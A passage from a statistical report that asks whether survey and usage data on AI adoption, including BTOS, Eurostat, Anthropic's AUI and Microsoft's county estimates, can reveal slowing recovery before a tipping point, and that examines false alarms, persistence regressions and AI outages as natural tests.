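These figures refer to the observed variance, which includes sampling error. In the uneven example, the observed variance must rise from 19.9 to 34.8 squared points, a factor of 1.75. Sampling error stays at 9.2, so the true variance would have to rise from 10.7 to 25.6, a factor of 2.4.

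For EU countries, by contrast, the problem is too few units, not imprecise measurement. The three highest and three lowest adoption rates for 2025 imply a variance of at least 56 squared percentage points across the 27 countries, whatever the other 21 rates are. A standard error of 2 points in every country would add only 4 to that variance. More precise surveys would therefore barely help, and there are no more EU countries to add.

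Frequent data also lead to more false alarms. BTOS has 26 waves a year, so an analyst who tests every wave at the 5 percent level should expect about 1.3 false alarms a year from each indicator. A stricter threshold would prevent most of them, but an indicator would then have to rise more to trigger an alarm.

### When units or waves are not independent

The thresholds depend on three assumptions, none of which quite holds: that the units are independent, that the two waves are independent of each other, and that the figures are roughly normally distributed.

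Extreme values make the variance less stable. Kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extremes, is 3 for a normal distribution and about 4.4 for the states in LendingTree's data. With that kurtosis and only 51 units, the variance would have to double for the change to be detectable.

Correlation between units reduces their effective number. If 722 commuting zones carried only as much information as 58 independent ones, the threshold would rise from 1.16 to about 1.7. If they carried only as much as ten, the variance would have to quadruple. Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole blocks of neighbouring places instead of single places, as *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* does with census tracts. This is hard with 50 states, which would form only a handful of blocks.

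Correlation between survey waves can make a rise in variance easier to detect. States with high adoption in one wave tend to have high adoption in the next, so the two waves share some of their chance variation. With a correlation of 0.9, a test designed for repeated measurements could detect a 1.27-fold rise in variance across 51 states. But if 46 percent of the observed variance is sampling error and different panels answer in each wave, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.54. That would lower the smallest detectable rise only from 1.75-fold to 1.6-fold.

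Close to a tipping point, adding units may stop improving the estimate of variance. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* proves that, in its model, a single slow fluctuation shared by the whole network comes to dominate. Units move by different amounts but they move together, so 5,000 units provide hardly more information about the variance than 50. However many units there are, the standard deviation of the variance measured from one snapshot approaches √2 times its expected value. About one snapshot in four would then show less than a tenth of the expected variance, so a single low reading would not show that the tipping point is far away.

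### Lasting differences between places

Even when corrected for sampling error, the variance across units only partly reflects how slowly they recover. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* splits the true variance into lasting differences between the units' normal levels and temporary fluctuations around those levels. Slower recovery increases the fluctuations, but the lasting differences can grow or shrink for other reasons and may hide the warning. In simulations in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, weakening the links between units reduced their lasting differences so much that the raw variance fell as the tipping point approached.

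Nobody knows how much of the variance between states comes from fluctuations and how much from lasting differences. As a hypothetical example, fluctuations might account for 2 of the 10.7 squared points and lasting differences for the other 8.7. In the standard theory, the variance of fluctuations doubles when recovery becomes half as fast, so it would rise from 2 to 4. The observed total would then rise from 19.9 to 21.9, an increase of 10 percent, but the test requires an increase of 75 percent.

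*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* corrects for units' different baselines by subtracting each unit's average over five early readings before calculating the variance. In eight of its ten simulated conditions, the adjusted variance steepened significantly before the tipping point in at least 85 percent of networks. Subtracting a baseline did not make skewness or Moran's I reliable. Near a tipping point, both settle at values that depend on the network, so there is no general rule for whether a rise or a fall is the warning.

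With BTOS, the baseline would remove the 8.7 points of lasting differences but leave the sampling error, and error in the baseline itself would add a fifth to that. Doubling the fluctuations would then raise the adjusted variance from 13.4 to 15.4, or 15 percent. If the analyst also pooled six waves at a time, the same doubling would raise it from about 4.2 to 6.2, or 47 percent. That increase is much closer to being large enough to detect with 51 units, but it is still too small.

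Changes to the survey's wording also limit the number of comparable readings. Five pooled readings take 60 weeks, but the wording that the Bureau introduced in November 2025 lasted for only 24 waves, or four pooled readings, before the Bureau replaced it with "Super Intelligence".

A baseline works best when normal levels are stable, but adoption is rising. If half the states have gained 4 points since the baseline and half have gained 8, the difference adds about 4 squared points to the variance. This increase is unrelated to recovery and is twice as large as the one from the doubled fluctuations.

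### Could a statistical model supply more units?

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind Microsoft's country figures, which then covered 147 economies. Microsoft's researchers extended it to 3,143 U.S. counties and similar areas in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If these areas were independent, an 8 percent rise in variance across them would be statistically significant.

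The county estimates are not independent, however. Many counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable figure, so a model combines each county's own data with its neighbours' rates, its state's pattern, the age of its population and how urban it is. Estimates for large counties are based mostly on their own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from the other information. Misra and colleagues also replaced the results for 268 counties with simpler estimates based on age and state.

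The model assumes that neighbouring places are alike, which is sensible for estimating roughly how many people in a county use AI. When Misra and colleagues left out a whole state and predicted its larger counties from national patterns, the predictions differed from the full estimates by only 2 points on average. But Moran's I measures how alike neighbouring places are, so a high value would partly reflect the model's assumption.

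The modelling also affects the variance. If a county's own data suggest 40 percent and other information suggests 20 percent, a model that gives the county's data a weight of 0.2 produces an estimate of 24 percent. If more Microsoft users then appear in the data and the weight rises to 0.5, the estimate becomes 30 percent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Variance across small counties would therefore tend to rise as the data improved, whereas in BTOS it rises as the data get worse.

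A final step multiplies every county's estimate by the same number, so that the weighted average matches Microsoft's national figure. According to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026), that figure has risen by three percentage points since the end of 2025, to just over 30 percent. Even if the county estimates were otherwise unchanged, scaling them up to match this rise would increase their variance by about 22 percent, well over the threshold for 3,143 independent units.

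### A false alarm from yes-or-no answers

With access to individual survey replies, an analyst could treat firms as the units and score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share p of firms say yes, the average is p. The firms that said yes are 1 − p above it and the others are p below it, so

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Firms using AI | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 4.1 |
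| 10% | 0.090 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −1.5 |

As more firms adopt AI, variance rises until half have adopted it and then falls, whatever is driving adoption. Skewness falls throughout. Both depend only on the adoption rate, so neither adds any information to it.

BTOS data would already have triggered this alarm. The Federal Reserve reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year before the survey question was broadened in November 2025. That implies a rise from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent, which increases p(1 − p) by 61 percent. The measured rate then doubled from 10 percent in late 2025 to 20 percent in early 2026, according to Garcia Luna's Minneapolis Fed article *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). This raises the variance by another 78 percent, and much of the increase came from the new wording.

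The same arithmetic probably explains why variance dropped just before the collapse in Kéfi and colleagues' simulation, where each patch of ground either had vegetation or didn't. Once plants cover less than half the ground, p(1 − p) falls with every patch that dies.

The variance across individual yes-or-no answers depends only on the share of firms using AI, p, so rescaling it cannot add information. Grouping firms by state can, because adoption rates may differ between states by more or less than chance would produce. The corrected variance between states can be divided by p(1 − p) to adjust for the overall adoption rate. For LendingTree's figures and the uneven example, this gives 0.7 percent, so knowing which state a firm is in helps very little in predicting whether it uses AI.

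This adjustment only partly prevents the false alarm. If every state's rate doubled, raising the average from 10 to 20 percent, the variance between states would quadruple while p(1 − p) rose 1.78-fold, so the adjusted variance would still more than double.

### A false alarm from places that start at different times

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. If several places follow the same curve but start at different times, their adoption rates diverge in the steep part and converge at the top.

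The table shows three invented regions, each a year behind the one before it. In every region, the ratio of users to non-users grows 2.7-fold a year.

| Year | Late region | Middle region | Early region | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27 |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 128 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 368 |
| 3 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 534 |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 368 |
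| 6 | 88% | 95% | 98% | 27 |

In this example, variance rises twentyfold in three years and then returns to its starting value, even though there is no tipping point and no region influences another. Skewness is positive in the early years, zero in year 3 and negative afterwards.

The logit scale removes the false alarm here. The logit of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and it turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line. On that scale the three regions are spaced exactly 1 apart in every year, so the variance of their logits stays at 1.

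In Denmark, Finland and Germany, adoption grew by similar proportions between 2025 and 2026. The variance across the three countries doubled when adoption was measured in percentage points and rose by about 60 percent on the logit scale, but it barely changed on a logarithmic scale. Three countries are far too few for a test, but they show that whether a warning appears can depend on the scale. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results, and distrust a signal that appears on only one.

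The logit scale also fails when places have different ceilings. If adoption levels off at 40 percent in a farming region but continues to 95 percent in a city, their logits keep moving apart with no tipping point in either place. Small samples also cause problems, because the logit exaggerates errors near 0 and 100 percent, and a cell with no yes answers has an undefined logit.

Another option is to subtract the expected adoption curve, but each place needs its own. Subtracting the national trend takes the same number from every place, so the variance across places doesn't change. Fitting a separate curve to each place means estimating when adoption started, how fast it is growing and where it will level off. With Eurostat's five waves, fitting those three parameters would remove about three fifths of any random variation and much of any real disturbance. This approach needs considerably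 longer series than anyone has.

### Changes that move every unit together

The release of a new AI model may raise use across the whole country in the same week. If use rises by the same number of percentage points everywhere, variance, skewness and spatial correlation do not change, because they depend only on distances from the average. This is an advantage of comparing places over following one national series. However, a release that raises use more in places with many office workers would still change the indicators, as would an outage confined to one region.

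Despite this advantage, the variance between units can miss a tipping point that they all approach together. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* shows that if all units are alike, have the same number of links and face equal disturbances, the slow fluctuation near a tipping point moves them all equally. It therefore doesn't appear in the variance between units, which stays bounded right up to the tipping point. Firms that face the same competitors and buy the same AI models might simultaneously lose their ability to recover. Their slower recovery would appear in their average but hardly at all in the differences between them.

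### What each source can support

This table counts a statistic as feasible if there are enough units, measured precisely enough, to detect a sizeable change. The statistics in every row can still produce the false alarms described above, and nearly all the figures measure adoption or use, not delegation.

| Source | Usable units | Error per unit | Frequency | Feasible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
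| BTOS by state, single wave | About 50 | About 2 to 4 points | Every two weeks | Variance, if it at least doubles |
| BTOS by state, six waves pooled | About 50 | About 0.6 to 1.6 points | Every 12 weeks | Variance; Moran's I for large changes |
| BTOS by sector | 19 | 1 point or less in 2023–24, except in management; larger now | Every two weeks | None, because there are too few units |
| Eurostat by country | 27 | At most 2 points in Poland | Yearly | Variance, if it more than doubles |
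| Eurostat by industry within countries | Up to 378 | Typically 1 to 2.5 points | Yearly | Variance and skewness |
| Eurostat by region | Fewer than 230 | Larger than for countries | Yearly, from 2023 | Variance and Moran's I, in regions that report every year |
| Anthropic's AUI by country | About 117 | Up to 7 percent of the AUI, or more with repeat users | Five readings, two of them comparable | All three on a log scale, but no trend yet |
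| Microsoft by country | Up to 147 | Depends on the model | Quarterly in early 2026 | Variance and skewness, without filled-in values |
| Microsoft by county | 3,143, heavily smoothed | Depends on the model | First released in May 2026 | None reliably |
| OpenAI's country ranks | 144 | Added noise, largest for small countries | Quarterly | Spatial correlation of ranks |
| Ramp's public series by industry | 7 | Mostly bias from who its customers are | Monthly | None, because there are too few units |
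| Exposure by commuting zone | 722, far fewer of them independent | Errors shared between similar zones | Only when researchers revise the ratings | None as a warning; useful for grouping places |

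## Can repeated waves show units recovering more slowly?

Variance, skewness and spatial correlation detect slow recovery only through its effect on data from a single point in time. When the same units appear in several waves, an analyst can measure recovery directly by estimating the persistence coefficient with a regression. Anthropic has already run this kind of regression on American states, though for a different purpose.

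### Many short records in place of a long one

Suppose a freight broker normally lets AI set 10 percent of its prices. A free trial pushes the share to 30 percent, and in the next wave it is 26 percent. Of the 20-point deviation, 16 points remain, so the broker's persistence coefficient, β, is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. One broker proves little, because something else may have happened to it between the waves. With many brokers, the analyst can fit a single line:

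deviation now = β × deviation one wave earlier + new disturbances

The slope β converts to a half-life, the time a deviation takes to shrink by half:

half-life in waves = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β)

A deviation has a half-life of one wave when β is 0.5, about three waves when it is 0.8 and about six and a half when it is 0.9. When β is 1, deviations never fade. If recovery is slowing, β should move towards 1 in later waves.

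Each pair of successive readings adds one point to the regression, whichever unit it comes from. The 730 daily readings in one of Boulton and colleagues' windows make 729 pairs, and so do 729 firms that each answer twice. Pooling firms this way works only if they recover at similar speeds. Otherwise the estimate is weighted towards the slowest firms, because they are the ones still far from normal.

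Comparing two values of β takes at least three waves, since waves 1 and 2 give one value and waves 2 and 3 give the next. The comparison also needs many units. If the units are independent and the measurements exact, the standard error of β is about √((1 − β²) ÷ n). With 50 states, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would be no larger than its standard error. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 430 units, slightly more than Europe's 378 country-industry pairs.

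### Anthropic's estimate for American states

In January 2026, Anthropic compared the AUI, its index of Claude use per working-age person, across states in August and November 2025:

ln(AUI in November) = α + β × ln(AUI in August) + error

Under the model's assumptions, the constant α is zero and every state's AUI is moving towards 1. With a β of 0.77, the District of Columbia's AUI would fall from 3.82 in August to about 2.8 in November.

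Anthropic estimated a β of 0.77, or 0.76 when it gave states with larger workforces more weight. Both are significantly below 1 and imply a half-life of about eight months, so each state would close most of its gap in little more than two years. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same AUI, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 over the same three months. For comparison, Anthropic took a β of 0.99, which implies a half-life of about 17 years, as typical of important 20th-century technologies.

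Anthropic also corrected for random errors in the AUI, which would make β too low. It predicted each state's August AUI from how closely the state's mix of jobs matched the work people do with Claude, and used the prediction in place of the measured figure. Job statistics come from a separate source, so they should be unrelated to sampling errors in the AUI. This method, called two-stage least squares, gave a β of 0.89, or 0.86 with weights. With those values, states would take four to five years to close 90 percent of the gap.

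Together, the two methods gave the forecast that use per person would be equal across states in 2 to 5 years. Anthropic warned that it had only three months of data and could not rule out much slower convergence. The corrected estimates were also less precise, and only the unweighted one differed significantly from 1, at the lenient 10 percent level.

So far, states seem to be converging more slowly than forecast. After adding data for February 2026, Anthropic revised the forecast to 5 years with weights and 9 years without them. States were still converging, and the top five states' share of per-person use had fallen from 30 percent in August to 24 percent. But Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on that release, puts the Gini coefficient at 0.29 in February, so it fell by only 0.02 or 0.03 in the second three months. Countries were not converging.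 The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of the total from 45 to 48 percent.

Anthropic's June report covers April and May but does not update the estimate for states. The August, November and February samples are therefore the only three evenly spaced waves with a published comparison.

If "equal use" again means closing 90 percent of the gap, forecasts of 5 and 9 years imply a β of about 0.89 and 0.94. So β seems to have moved towards 1, as it would before a tipping point, but the change of about 0.05 is too small to mean much. With 51 units, the standard error of that change is about 0.08 even if the AUI contains no errors, and two-stage least squares makes it larger.

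### Why convergence is a poor guide to recovery

A more precise estimate would still not show whether states are recovering more slowly, because Anthropic measured how quickly states become alike. Recovery is a state's return to its own normal level, which need not be an AUI of 1. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in AUI between states. The District of Columbia has many such workers, so most of its lead is probably not a temporary disturbance.

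Slowing convergence may just mean that states are nearing their different normal levels. In the invented example below, a state's normal level is 0.5 on the log scale (an AUI of about 1.65). It starts at 1, and its true deviation halves with each wave.

| Wave | Log of AUI | Deviation from the state's own normal level | True β | β if the analyst assumes a normal level of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
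| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The state recovers at the same rate throughout, but the measured β rises towards 1. If most states behaved like this one, Anthropic's regression would appear to show critical slowing down.

### Noise makes recovery look faster

Random error lowers β because an error in one wave has usually gone by the next, just as a real deviation would have after a quick recovery. Roughly,

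observed β = true β × reliability

where reliability is the share of the observed variance that is real. A true β of 0.99 with 78 percent reliability gives 0.77. The same estimate that Anthropic obtained could therefore come from states whose differences have a half-life of 17 years.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to have reduced the AUI's reliability to 78 percent. Errors would have to shift a typical state's AUI by around 30 percent, but the average state supplies about 4,000 conversations, which implies an error of under 2 percent if each comes from a different person. The Gini coefficient also suggests some real convergence, because it fell by 14 percent, about what a β of 0.86 would produce if no new shocks affected the states.

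If the gap between 0.77 and 0.89 isn't chance, something else must explain most of it, possibly a conference or a burst of work by a few heavy users during a sample week. Two-stage least squares removes such temporary variation along with sampling error, because a state's mix of jobs cannot predict either. This suits a study of convergence but is a serious drawback for early warning, where the analyst wants to measure temporary rises and the recoveries that follow.

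The correction also assumes that a state's mix of jobs affects its November AUI only through its August AUI. This is doubtful, because the state figures leave out Claude Code, so programmers' move to it would lower the AUI most in states with many programmers.

A better correction for this purpose would be to split each wave's conversations at random into two halves and use one half's AUI to predict the other's. Sampling errors in the halves are unrelated, but a real disturbance appears in both. Anthropic could do this with its own records, and the Census Bureau could do it with BTOS replies, where the need is greater. In the earlier example with uneven numbers of replies, reliability for single-wave state figures was 54 percent, so a true β of 0.99 would appear as 0.53. If the number of replies then halved, it would appear as 0.36. A falling response rate could therefore hide a real slowdown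 in recovery, and improving the survey could make recovery appear to slow when it had not.

### Lasting differences make recovery look slower

Permanent gaps between units have the opposite effect. A state that is always five points above average is still five points above it in the next wave, and in the regression this looks like a deviation that has not faded.

In the earlier hypothetical split, lasting differences between states account for 8.7 squared percentage points of variance and temporary fluctuations for 2. If the fluctuations halve every wave, their true β is 0.5, but the regression gives (8.7 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10.7 = 0.91. If recovery slows until the true β is 0.8, the half-life triples and the variance of the fluctuations grows to about 4.2 squared points, but the estimate rises only to 0.94.

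Noise and lasting differences can also cancel out, so a plausible β is no evidence that the data are free of either.

The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's own average. In a short panel this creates another bias, whose size the economist Stephen Nickell worked out in 1981. Suppose a firm's three readings are 10, 10 and 40 percent. The jump in the last wave raises the firm's average to 20, so after the subtraction the regression uses values of -10, -10 and 20 points. The first two waves now look like a dip below normal, although nothing unusual happened in them.

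The next table applies Nickell's formula to a very large number of units with no measurement error.

| True β | Estimate from 3 waves | 5 waves | 10 waves | 24 waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The bias depends on the number of waves, so adding units does not reduce it. Eurostat has five waves, and a firm in BTOS supplies at most five. With five waves, a true β of 0.8 is estimated as 0.28, which implies a half-life of about half a wave instead of three waves.

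The table also shows that re-estimating β as each wave arrives, using all the data so far, can produce a false alarm. The estimate would rise from 0.28 after five waves to 0.56 after ten, even though the true value stayed at 0.8. Using the same number of waves for every estimate avoids this. Economists have methods that remove the bias itself by using earlier readings as predictors, but these become very imprecise as β approaches 1, which is when a warning matters most.

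### How often each source would have to look

A wave has to take place while some of the disturbance remains. But if waves are very close together, almost all of the disturbance remains at the next one whether or not recovery has slowed. The table shows how β would change if the half-life doubled, for disturbances of three different lengths. It leaves out noise and the biases just described.

| Source | Interval | Half-life rises from 3 to 6 days | From 4 to 8 weeks | From 6 to 12 months |
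|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, state average | 2 weeks | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Anthropic's recent usage data | 1 month | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.47 to 0.69 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| BTOS, same firm | 12 weeks | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| Eurostat, country or industry | 1 year | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

Yearly surveys are useful only for disturbances that last many months, which rules out episodes like the one at Tarn Freight, the hypothetical broker.

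BTOS state averages are frequent enough to detect changes that take weeks, but each fortnight's average comes from different businesses. If true fluctuations have a variance of 2 squared percentage points and sampling error adds 9.2, a β of 0.71 would be estimated at about 0.13, even after the analyst removed the lasting differences between states.

Anthropic's monthly tables would suit the same disturbances and have far less sampling error. Anthropic could use its daily samples to calculate β for any interval, but outsiders have only one comparable pair of months, April and May, so they can calculate only one value of β. A monthly total also combines a bad week with three normal ones.

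Confidential BTOS records look statistically more promising. If 2,000 firms answered two waves 12 weeks apart, a rise in β from 0.73 to 0.85 would be about six times its standard error. However, firms answer only yes or no, so β has a narrower meaning here: the share of AI users that still use AI when next surveyed, minus the share of non-users that have started. If 90 percent of users continue and 5 percent of non-users start, β is 0.85. It would rise as AI became an ordinary tool that firms rarely drop, whether or not they were close to a tipping point.

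### Interruptions of access as tests

An outage or a ban has a known date, whereas a regression treats every movement as a possible disturbance. Output during the interruption shows whether people can manage without AI, and usage afterwards shows how quickly they return to it. If people are losing skills, similar interruptions should reduce output more each year, and people should take longer to adapt. A quick return to AI is harder to interpret, because people might just like the tool or might no longer be able to work without it.

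The best-known test came on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France, using public records from the code-hosting site GitHub. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity network Tor rose, so some people were probably getting round the block.

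Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain and does not reproduce the apparent shock and fast recovery. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they closed fewer reported issues. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's mistakes. This increase then shrank.

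In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months instead of about two weeks, using 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that productivity fell by 6.4 percent when developers lost access. After access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and joining discussions rose by 9.6 percent. They argue that a window of a few days is too short because software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing. If they are right, the damage built up over weeks rather than fading quickly. The studies also use different measures and comparison countries, so the ban does not establish the direction of the effect or a half-life.

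All three papers measure coding, not ChatGPT use. OpenAI's public data by country start in July 2024, too late to show how quickly Italians returned to ChatGPT after the ban. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it.

A US government order led to a more recent interruption. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic introduced the two models on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

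This shock was large and sudden, but it was a poor test of recovery because three days of use during the excitement of a launch cannot establish a normal level. Customers also had close substitutes. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The product had also changed when it came back. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) describes a new safety filter that could block harmless requests by mistake. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to charge extra for the model after 12 July. If use stayed low that month, the price and the limits would explain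 it just as well as slow recovery would.

Public data would not have shown most of this anyway. Anthropic's tables end in May. A firm that switched to Opus 4.8 would still have reported using AI to the Census Bureau, and Ramp's monthly figures would have combined the launch and most of the suspension in one total.

Short outages are far more common and have produced the best recovery data so far. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records the release of each new trading program and every trade it makes, so Wu could separate building software from running it. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs kept trading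 as usual.

Developers evidently relied on AI to write the programs, but the programs ran without it. Similarly, an AI outage at Tarn would stop price quotes at once if an AI system produced each quote, but customers would notice nothing if AI had only helped to write the pricing software.

A disturbance that ends within three days is much too short for the surveys or monthly usage data to capture. Part of the rebound was probably developers finishing work that the outage had delayed. Wu cannot see whether they switched to another provider during the outage, and the analysis covers only disruptions of 1 to 24 hours. Blockchain traders are also an unusual group. But outages, unlike bans, recur. Wu's main model estimates one average response for the whole 22 months, and separate estimates for early and late outages would show whether the fall was getting deeper or the rebound slower.

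Research from one other workplace is evidence against growing dependence. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept their faster pace, which suggests that they had learned from it.

Researchers can also create an interruption themselves. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without large language models for four days, kept diaries and then gave interviews. Such a study can record how people handled particular tasks, including whether they did them unaided, postponed them or gave up. A single round cannot show a trend, but repeating the study every year with the same people and comparable tasks could show whether they were finding it harder to do the work themselves.
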